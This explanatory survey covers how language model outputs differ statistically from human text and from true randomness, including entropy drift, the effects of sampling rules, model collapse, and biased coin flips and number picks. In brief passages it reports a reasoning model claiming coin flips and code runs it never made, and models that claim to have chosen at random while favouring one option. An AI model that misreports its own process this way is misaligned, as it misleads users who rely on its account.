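GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the drift might have disappeared as models grew. Cao and colleagues tested this in 2025, starting with a simplified model of how generated text goes wrong. Training consists of counting m tokens drawn independently from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a. The model then generates tokens at their training frequencies until it produces one that appeared only once in training. After that it is derailed, and every later token has C nats of extra entropy.

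The chance q of derailing at each step is the number of tokens seen once divided by m, which is the monofact rate for tokens instead of facts. While few texts have derailed, the average entropy at step t is about q × t × C above its starting level. If q is 0.0001 and C is 5 nats, the average entropy has risen by about 0.5 nats after 1,000 tokens.

As the amount of training data m grows, q falls in proportion to m^(1/a − 1). Cutting q to a tenth takes a thousand times more data if a is 1.5, and about a hundred billion times more if a is 1.1. Word frequencies in human text have an exponent close to 1, so new rare words keep appearing as the sample grows, and the share of words seen only once hardly falls.

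Cao and colleagues then measured 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind, gave the models 128 tokens of human text to start from, and limited samples to 1,024 tokens. They plotted the gap between entropy and log loss against model size on logarithmic scales, so the slope is the scaling exponent.

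| Text | Power-law exponent a | Predicted scaling exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by about 26%. With −0.35 the gap shrinks by about 55%, and with an exponent of zero, size makes no difference. Larger models therefore drift noticeably less on code, but only slightly less, if at all, on ordinary prose.

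The measured exponents follow the predicted order, but this only weakly supports the simplified model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison covers only three kinds of text. The prediction also concerns the amount of training data, while the measurements concern model size, and developers don't always increase the two together. The formula doesn't strictly apply to Wikipedia, because a power law with an exponent below 1 can't sum to one over an unlimited vocabulary. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers added a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text. They couldn't check this, since only Pythia's training details are public.

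In all three kinds of text, the models' log loss on human writing stayed level or fell slightly from the start of a passage to the end. This agrees with the principle of entropy rate constancy, proposed by Genzel and Charniak in 2002, that each word of human text carries about the same amount of new information given everything before it. The entropy of the models' own text rose steadily over the same distance, so the drift can't be explained by text naturally becoming less predictable as it goes on. On Wikipedia and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while on code it rose more slowly in larger models.

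Average entropy can hide large differences between samples. Cao and colleagues sorted excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations by entropy. An excerpt with 0.07 nats per token was a fluent description of an episode of *The Office*, and they note that excerpts with such low entropy are either repetitive or copied from the training data. Excerpts with about 2.5 nats per token were mostly readable prose, while one with 7.6 consisted of stray symbols and fragments of web code. Excerpts at both extremes also scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity to human text.

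### Too little entropy after instruction tuning

Chatbots write long, coherent replies even though their base models drift. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example instructions and replies, lowers entropy but raises the log loss on human text. The largest tuned models had entropy below their log loss, whereas base models have entropy above it. Lowering the temperature, like truncation, also raises the log loss on human text. The temperature that brought entropy in line with log loss was about the same for small and large models, as one would expect if they drift at similar rates.

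Llama 3 was an exception, since instruction tuning appeared to increase its calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect that the software was splitting text into tokens incorrectly, so this result may be weak evidence about the model. They also caution that the effect of model size varied between model families.

A higher log loss means the model gives less probability to some of what people write, so these remedies reduce variety along with the drift. Cao and colleagues proved that, in principle, the drift can be reduced without reducing variety. Their method extends the one-step correction to the rest of the text. It raises a token's probability to the power 1 + α and multiplies the result by exp(−α × future entropy), where future entropy is the model's total uncertainty about the text after that token.

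In the earlier example, A has ten equally likely continuations, so the future entropy after A is log 10. With α = 1, A's score is 0.6² × 1/10 = 0.036 and B's is 0.4² = 0.16, so B again gets 82%. The method matches the whole-text power exactly here because A's continuations are equally likely. In general it is an approximation that is most accurate when α is close to zero.

The future entropy of the corrected model is unknown until the later tokens have been corrected, so the procedure works backwards. It fits α for the last token, then trains a program to predict the remaining entropy at that point. It uses the prediction to fit α for the token before, and continues back to the first token. If the predictions are off by δ on average, the final gap is at most 2δ per token plus a small term for imperfect fitting. The corrected model's log loss is no higher than the original model's.

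The proof assumes that the predictors also work on texts they weren't trained on. Cao and colleagues consider this plausible for neural networks but haven't tested it. The full procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. For 1,024 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million predictors, each trained on data from repeated sampling. Looking only a few tokens ahead could take less computation, but the guarantee would be weaker.

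### Reasoning models and long outputs

Reasoning models write long traces before they answer, often far longer than the 1,024 tokens in these tests. Measurements on such models mostly show entropy falling. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the exponential of the entropy at each point in a text, which gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. This number usually fell as the text went on, in both base and tuned models. On exam questions, reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had fewer plausible next tokens than ordinary chat models at every length compared.

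The difference between these results and the upward drift in base models probably comes from sampling. Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%, and calculated entropy over those tokens. This removes most of the rare tokens that, according to Cao and colleagues, start the drift.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. Entropy rose sharply at that point, which confirms that unfamiliar input makes models less certain. It then fell again as the model continued, contradicting the assumption that a derailed model never recovers, at least when the software discards unlikely tokens.

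*ERR+* (2026) found that in reasoning traces that led to correct answers, entropy fell markedly after an initial period of exploration, but in traces that led to wrong answers it stayed high. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the total entropy came from a few tokens at transitions in the reasoning, and the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing. A fall in average entropy may therefore mean that a trace contains fewer transitions rather than that the model is surer of each step. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark real choices between lines of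 reasoning or only uncertainty.

None of these measurements compares entropy with log loss on human text, so they don't show whether reasoning traces are calibrated. That comparison would be hard to make because published human solutions leave out most of the exploration that a reasoning model writes down.

Errors can also keep building up when entropy is low. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the average gap between the confidence implied by token probabilities and actual accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first step of a reasoning chain to 0.312 at the eighth. A model can thus stay fluent while its probabilities become a worse guide to whether it is right.

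*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models working through long tasks made more errors when their input contained their own earlier errors. Asking a model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing Google's Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped it keep going longer, but older turns didn't matter in that task, as they would in a long proof or story.

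## How sampling rules change the statistics of generated text

Developers usually limit a model's drift into incoherent text by lowering the sampling temperature, discarding the least likely tokens (truncation), or both. Either change makes some tokens more common than the model's own probabilities imply, and others rarer or impossible.

The case for truncation is that a model's probability estimates are least reliable for unlikely tokens. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in five million. Their combined probability is 1% at each step, so a reply of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2022 account by Hewitt and colleagues, who called truncation "desmoothing". On this view, the model has spread some probability over tokens that don't belong in a given position, and truncation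 is meant to remove it.

### One distribution under four rules

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) defines the common truncation rules. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

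Suppose a model has generated "She ordered a cup of" and has five candidates for the next word. The last column gives the total variation distance from the model's own probabilities.

| Rule | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Cider | Sake | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 50% | 25% | 14% | 8% | 3% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.24 |
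| Top-k, k = 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 51.5% | 25.8% | 14.4% | 8.2% | 0 | 0.03 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 56.2% | 28.1% | 15.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

A low temperature keeps every word possible but exaggerates the differences between their probabilities. If a model makes tea twice as likely as coffee and about 17 times as likely as sake, a temperature of 0.5 raises those ratios to 4 and about 278. Truncation removes the rarest words but keeps tea twice as likely as coffee. The total variation distance between the truncated and original distributions equals the probability removed.

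Small losses at each step add up. If a model matched human text perfectly and top-p removed 3% of the probability at every step, the model could no longer produce about 95% of real 100-token passages. Truncation brings samples closer to the target only if the removed words were errors. Removing "cup" from the ways people order sake corrects the model if nobody orders it that way but introduces an error if 3% of people do, and top-p cannot distinguish the two cases.

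*Top-H Decoding* (2025) points out that min-p's cut-off depends only on the top token's probability. In the example, the cut-off is 10%. If four words equally shared the 50% that doesn't go to tea, min-p would keep them all, but if ten words shared it, min-p would remove them all and the model would always write "tea". The order in which the software applies top-p and temperature also matters. Top-p at 0.9 keeps four words if applied before the temperature is lowered to 0.5, but only tea and coffee if applied afterwards.

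Of these settings, only temperature 1 without truncation preserves the model's proportions, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can avoid this trade-off, but their proof relies on a procedure that takes too much computation to run.

Without truncation, raising the temperature reduces quality more in some models than in others. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models on 50 questions each from grade-school mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. Every truncation rule helped the fragile models at 1.3. For the robust models La Rosa compared, no rule clearly improved accuracy at 0.7 or 1.0, although with so few questions a gain of up to 9 points remains possible.

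Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0. In July 2026, the default in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs was 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged unless the user adds truncation. However, a post-trained assistant's probabilities may already be far from the frequencies in human text.

### Randomness and factual accuracy

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence that random sampling reduces accuracy. They had base models continue sentences about topics covered in Wikipedia, then counted the named people, places and other entities that didn't appear in the relevant article. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 52.4% of entities were missing from the article under top-p sampling at 0.9, and 39.9% under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. But a third of the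 greedy continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.2% of the sampled ones.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow "Her father", but few words can truthfully complete "Her father was born in". Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks the nucleus as each sentence proceeds. For the t-th token of a sentence,

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1)),

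where λ sets the rate of decay and ω is a floor. The value returns to p when a new sentence begins. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the five-word distribution above would keep four words at the start of a sentence, two at the third token and only tea from the seventh token onwards.

With these settings the error rate fell to 42.1%, close to that of greedy decoding, and 7.1% of continuations ended in repetition. Diversity, measured by the number of distinct four-word sequences relative to text length, fell from 0.88 to 0.55. The method therefore improves accuracy but reduces variety, though it loses less variety than lowering p does for the same gain in accuracy. The error measure is rough, since an entity missing from one article isn't necessarily false, but it agreed fairly well with an expert's judgements of 200 continuations.

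Later results suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on the task. In La Rosa's experiment, the fragile models lost accuracy mainly because their outputs rambled on to the token limit or never gave an answer, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. A model working through a problem can recover from an odd word, but a wrong digit in a birth year is immediately an error. La Rosa's tests therefore don't overturn Lee and colleagues' result for open-ended factual writing.

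### Words and phrases

Generated text uses fewer different words and phrases than human text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million tokens from various models with eight million written by people. The human text contained 122,758 different words and the generated text 46,260. In the human text, 89% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 69% in the generated text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the generated text. The two collections did not come from the same prompts, so part of the gap may reflect a narrower range of topics in the generated text.

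Individual texts can show the opposite pattern. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 generated texts with 240 human ones by measuring how many different words appear in a moving window. The generated texts scored 43.0 and the human texts 38.5. Both findings can be true, because a thousand essays that all use the same 200 words could each look varied even though their combined vocabulary would be only 200 words.

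*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that generated text was easier to predict from context than human text, even though its words were rarer on average. A word that is rare in the language can still be the most likely choice in a particular sentence, and a low temperature then makes it more frequent.

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) measured how the word choice and grammar of six models differ from those of human writers. The researchers took 12,000 human texts in several genres, gave the models the first 500 or so words of a text, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. It also used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often.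 Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Sampling rules can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3's base models used words and grammar at rates much closer to human ones than its instruction-tuned versions did. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may favour different words, but more recent work on editing also finds changes in style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, when revising people's essays, three models raised the frequency of adjectives by 57–90% and cut that of pronouns by 40–60%. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

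Lengths can also become more uniform. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), research abstracts written by people averaged 189 tokens, with a standard deviation of 52, while abstracts rewritten by a model averaged 143, with a standard deviation of 21. Despite their more varied lengths, the human abstracts were slightly more similar to one another in content.

### Repetition within a text

File compression gives a simple test for repetition. Programs such as gzip replace repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences, so repetitive text shrinks more. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) applied gzip to 1,000 human and 1,000 generated documents of similar length from Reinhart and colleagues' texts. The generated documents shrank more on average, even though the two groups had about the same spread of word frequencies. The extra regularity therefore seems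 to come from how the words are arranged.

The gap in compressibility between human and generated text grew with length. Human text stopped becoming more compressible after about 20 sentences, while generated text kept becoming more so. Two of the six models were base models, which may explain part of this difference, since Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama's base models tend to repeat themselves. One document contained the name "Deborah" 308 times. Hadad and colleagues found a weaker difference between people and AI agents in social media posts, so compression is less informative about short, fragmented text.

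### Variety across replies

A model can write a varied reply and then give nearly the same one to the next user. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the similarity of every pair, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

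*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) showed that these scores overstate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20–32% of pairs also exceeded 0.8. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time can score that high just because both are short metaphors about time.

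Generated text still shows some concentration when researchers count the ideas in it directly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared time to a river. Whether this is miscalibration depends on how often people would choose a river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. Nobody has measured that for this request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of the supposedly human replies.

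### Comparing whole distributions

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes MAUVE, which condenses the comparison between human and generated text into a single score. The software converts the texts into vectors, groups the vectors into clusters and calculates each source's share of every cluster. It then measures the KL divergence of each source's distribution from a range of mixtures of the two. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the distributions are closer.

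MAUVE compares both human text and model text with mixtures of the two, which makes the score usable with truncated sampling. Truncation can make log loss infinite by assigning zero probability to tokens that appear in human text, but the divergence of human text from an equal mixture cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Comparing both sources with the mixtures also lets MAUVE penalise a model for generating text unlike what people write and for failing to generate the kinds of text they do write.

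Like binning, MAUVE can miss wrong frequencies inside clusters when the share of every cluster is right. Its single score also doesn't show which words or topics are off. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) instead measures separate dimensions of style and divides each difference by the normal variation between two consecutive passages from the same human text, a human baseline that the metaphor experiment lacked.

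### When generated text becomes training data

Rare items can disappear if developers train new models on generated text, a process known as model collapse. Chance alone can cause this, even if each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose one in 1,000 original texts mentions sake, and each model writes 1,000 texts to train the next. There is a 37% chance that none of the first model's texts mentions sake, in which case no later model will mention it either. After ten rounds, the chance that sake has vanished is about 84%.

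Sampling rules speed this up. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove sake from the five-word distribution in the first round. At a temperature of 0.5, each round squares the previous round's probabilities and rescales them, so by the third round 99.6% of orders are for tea and fewer than one in a billion are for sake.

Mixing in real text keeps sake from disappearing. If half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution, tea's share of the data settles at about 72% and sake's at about 1.5%, half its real frequency. Samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5 are still about 95% tea. Restoring the original proportions would also require changing the sampling rule.

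*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a similar effect in a single round of training. The researchers trained small language models to match another model's token probabilities after top-k or top-p truncation. Heavy truncation raised the small models' log loss on real text, because they had learned nothing about the discarded tokens. Training them partly on the real next tokens removed much of this increase.

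## What models do when asked for random choices

Researchers can check a model's frequencies more easily when they know the target exactly, as when they ask for a random number from 1 to 10. Renda and colleagues ran one of the first such studies in 2023. They asked for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and collected 510 from ChatGPT-4 and 200 from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The numbers from both models were far from evenly spread.

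Another experiment tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters by reading the probability of each of the 100 two-decimal numbers directly from the model. Larger models came closer to an even spread, and adding up to ten example draws to the prompt usually helped. Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was further from an even spread than the original. The largest models had low errors when the prompt included many examples, but even they had trouble with a harder target, a small grammar with a set probability for each rule.

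### How a test works

A test needs a fixed prompt, a set number of separate calls, and a statistic that compares the results with those expected by chance. For a fair coin, the share of heads over n flips has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). This is 3.5 percentage points for 200 flips, so about 95% of such runs give between 43% and 57% heads. For 50 flips, it is 7.1 points. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would pass a test of 50 flips about three times in four, but would almost never pass one of 1,000.

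For choices with more options, researchers often use the chi-square statistic. They take the difference between each option's actual and expected count, square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results. If 100 calls for a number from 1 to 10 return 7 eighty times and 8 twenty times, the statistic is 580. A fair process would exceed 21.7 only 1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, using a 1% cut-off. When each call asked for a single number, ten models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only on a two-outcome lottery with a 70% chance of one outcome. When the models had to give all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model on one.

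### Favourite answers

The simplest failure is returning one answer far too often. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that GPT-4 gave heads in 89% of single coin flips at temperature 1, and that Llama 3.1 never gave tails, even at temperature 1.5.

Models also favour some numbers over others when asked to pick one at random. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for one number at a time, from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. He tested seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in all. The most common answer was usually 3 in the smallest range and 7 in the middle one. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 returned 7 in about 80% of their calls for a number from 1 to 10. In the largest range, 37, 47 and 73 were common, and most models never returned a number below 20 or above 90. For the range 1 to 5, every combination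 failed a chi-square test for uniformity. Uniform sampling would produce a result as uneven as the least uneven combination about twice in a quadrillion attempts.

Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem. One of the six models was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning. It often proposed rolling imaginary dice or running a Python function that it had no way to run. One reply described turning seven coin flips into a number N from 0 to 127, then answering N + 1 if N was at most 99 and N − 28 otherwise. The reply described this as a unique mapping, but the method gives each number from 72 to 99 two chances and every other number one. It would be biased even with real coins, and the model made up the flips. The model's final answer also often differed from the number it had reached in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's answers were among the most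 varied in the study but still far from uniform.

More recent models also return some answers too often. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven models that accept both text and images. They made 50 calls per task at temperature 1, with explicit reasoning turned off. Asked to choose an integer from −10 to 10, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the same number every time in English, and did so again in Chinese. Most of the other models returned 3, 7, −3 and −7 too often.

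Models also choose unevenly when the random choice is part of a longer text. Zhao and colleagues asked for descriptions of people in coats, each in one of seven equally likely colours, but 96% of Llama 3.3's coats were green. A model's own account of its choice can be wrong too. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when models chose between two options, such as "male" and "female", those that claimed to have answered at random mostly favoured one of the two.

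### Too many switches and too few long runs

When models write a whole sequence of coin flips, they usually switch between heads and tails too often. Most of the models that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested averaged about five switches in eight flips, even at higher temperatures, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin. At temperature zero, GPT-4 often alternated strictly. Its token probability for heads was about 0.1% after one head and 99.6% after one tail.

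Long runs were also rare. A fair coin flipped 20 times produces at least four identical results in a row about 77% of the time, but the models almost never wrote even three heads in a row. Frequent switching partly explains this. If a model switches five times out of seven, the chance that its next three flips all repeat the last one is about 2%, compared with 12.5% for a fair coin. But a sequence can switch as often as a fair coin and still lack long runs. Repeating HHTT, for example, produces a switch half the time but never a run longer than two. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 and Llama 3 began to write too many runs of two while still avoiding longer ones.

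Llama 3 also began 97.4% of its 655 sequences with HTHH, which a fair coin produces 6.25% of the time. Llama 3.1 splits text into tokens in the same way but doesn't show this pattern, so the cause is probably Llama 3's training.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for coin flips in samples of text commonly used for training. In about two million documents, they found fewer than 20 sequences of ten or more flips. Most strings of the letters H and T came from computer code, and in these strings H is followed by another H 62–81% of the time. Models therefore can't have learned to alternate by copying such strings. They suggest that the alternation comes from a broader learned idea of what a random sequence looks like, though they didn't trace its source.

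### Language, format and order

The language of a request should not change the odds of a fair coin flip. Zheng and colleagues asked for a single flip 50 times in each of four languages. The table gives the share of the more common result.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
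| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

In 50 fair flips, the more common side comes up 64% of the time or less in about 97% of cases, so we would expect about one of the 28 results to be above 64%, but 21 are. No model stays at or below 64% in every language, and Claude favours heads in French but tails in the other three languages. Language also affects number choices. When asked for a number from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 returned 7 every time in English but only 34% of the time in Japanese.

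The format of the answer can reverse a bias. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote coin flips with spaces between them, as in "H T H T", it switched between heads and tails 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Without the spaces, it switched only 38% of the time.

The order in which a prompt mentions heads and tails also affects how often a model starts with heads. A small Qwen model began 47% of its sequences with heads when the prompt mentioned heads first, and 91% when it mentioned tails first. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 76% to 50%. These figures are rough because more than half of each model's replies were unusable at the temperature used, 1.5.

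Models can favour a particular label even when the options have no content. When Zheng and colleagues offered four blank options, most models favoured C. In another task, they replaced the letters with α, β, γ and δ, and Claude picked γ 86% of the time and Grok 72%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how often γ appears in scientific writing. But γ and C were both third in the list, so a preference for the third position could explain both results.

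### Why a larger range can look more random

Zheng and colleagues asked models for random four-digit PINs and divided the entropy of the answers by the entropy of a uniform choice, so a perfectly even spread scores 1. Most models scored above 0.87, and Qwen reached 0.99, although the same models had been poor at flipping coins. Claude scored below 0.27 because it kept repeating the same PIN.

These high scores are weak evidence of randomness. There are 10,000 possible PINs and each model produced only 50, so under the stated formula no score can exceed ln 50 / ln 10,000, or about 0.42, even if all 50 differ. The reported figures must come from some other calculation. If that calculation divides by ln 50, a perfect score shows only that no PIN came up twice. A model that chose evenly among only 500 PINs would still score about 0.98, because 50 calls would produce few repeats, but a thief would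 have 20 times fewer PINs to try.

Testing the parts of each answer avoids this problem, because 50 PINs contain 200 digits, enough to show a strong preference for 7. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this idea to strings of 16 random characters, which resemble generated passwords. It tested 16,000 characters from each model, drawn from 95 possibilities, and every model failed. With the characters in standard computer order, the largest gap between actual and expected cumulative shares ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across models.

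A gap of that size needn't make a password easy to guess. A random 16-character password has about 105 bits of entropy. If a model drew 70% of its characters from one half of the set but was otherwise random, the password would lose only about 2 bits. Patterns between successive characters, like the alternation in coin flips, could reduce entropy far more, and counting single characters doesn't reveal them.

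### Comparison with people

People are also bad at making up random sequences, and psychologists have documented their errors for more than a century. Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared these results with those of the models:

| Measure | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that begin with heads | 50% | about 80% | 94% |
| Switches between neighbouring flips | 50% | about 60% | about 70% |
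| Error when predicting the next flip | 0.25 | just above 0.24 | usually lower |

The last row shows the average squared difference between a predicted probability of heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25, so a lower figure means the sequence is predictable. A gambler who predicted each flip with 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would get an error of 0.24. Llama 3's error was 0.149, equivalent to being right about 82% of the time. Llama 3.1 and, at high temperatures, GPT-3.5 were exceptions. Llama 3.1's error was 0.248, making it harder to predict than people are, and GPT-3.5 was about as hard to predict.

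Models therefore copy the direction of several human biases and usually exaggerate them. Their favourite numbers are also common human choices. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal poll of about 9,000 American college students, who strongly preferred 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. In a YouTube survey of 200,000 people choosing from 1 to 100, numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, were popular, and multiples of ten were the least popular.

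Models differ from people in other respects. People begin with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first and 67% when they mention tails first, while models respond to the order in different ways. Claude's preference for tails also differs from the human pattern. Models differ enough from one another that *FLIPS* (2026) identifies them by their supposedly random sequences, much as earlier research identified individual people by the random numbers they made up. A researcher who replaces human subjects with a model could therefore mistake that model's biases for human psychology.

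### What a higher temperature changes

Raising the temperature makes patterns in the output less rigid. GPT-4 stops alternating strictly, and each coin flip depends less on the one before. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave only a single number for the range 1 to 100 at a temperature of 0.1, but gave several at a temperature of 2.

Favourites are much harder to remove. At a temperature of 1.5, Llama 3 still gave heads in 97% of single flips and began 82% of its sequences with HTHH. If one token decides the flip and the software discards no tokens, 97% at a temperature of 1.5 corresponds to about 99.5% at temperature 1, and getting heads down to 60% would take a temperature of about 13. But even at 1.5, Van Koevering and Kleinberg had to discard 80% of Llama 3.1's sequences and 45% of GPT-4's because they contained too few readable flips.

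Coronado-Blázquez found that temperature made little difference to Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose answers varied even at 0.1. This is suspicious because a model that chooses one number 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at temperature 1 should choose the first about 98% of the time at 0.1. These models ran on a local computer, and the temperature setting may not have taken effect, so their results are weak evidence about temperature.

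### Learning from flips in the prompt

Showing a model actual flips changes its predictions more than describing the coin does. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that small open models gave to heads and tails, using 50 wordings of the prompt. Every model was biased towards heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, base models still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, mostly regardless of the stated rate. Models tuned to follow instructions matched the stated rate somewhat better, especially when the coin always landed on the same side.

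Three example flips from a biased coin were enough to bring the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true frequencies. More examples helped further, but even 100 didn't fully remove the error.

Gupta and colleagues compared the predictions with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose we start with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, then add each flip to the count for its side. The estimated chance of heads is the heads count divided by the total. After three heads and one tail, it is 4/6, or 67%. To allow for forgetting, Gupta and colleagues multiplied both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Older flips gradually lose influence if γ is below 1 and count as much as newer ones if it is 1.

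A γ of 0.88 fit Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters best, which means that all the flips it has seen count together for at most about eight recent ones. For the instruction-tuned version, γ was 0.47, or about two flips. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally shortens this memory, but they compared only three pairs of models, and in one of them, Mistral, the memory became longer.

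A short memory could explain why 100 examples weren't enough. With a γ of 0.88, the estimate for a fair coin would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, no matter how many flips the model was given, compared with 5 points for a plain average of 100 flips. However, Gupta and colleagues estimated γ from sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%. Giving recent flips more weight is sensible in that case, so the same models might give older flips more weight when the bias doesn't change.

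Larger models don't necessarily update their predictions better. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 flips, one per turn, from coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved towards 0% or 100% without enough evidence.

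### Clinical trials and exams

These biases would matter if a researcher used a model to assign patients in a clinical trial. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models to assign 20 patients to treatment or control at random with equal probability. Depending on the model, they switched groups from one patient to the next 66% to 80% of the time. The models alternated more on this request than on any other the researchers tried, such as rolling dice or generating binary digits. With the most predictable model, a doctor who knew the last patient's group could guess the next one correctly 80% of the time. The doctor could then delay enrolling a sick patient until the treatment group was likely to come up, which would make the two groups differ before treatment began. A conventional random number generator would avoid the problem.

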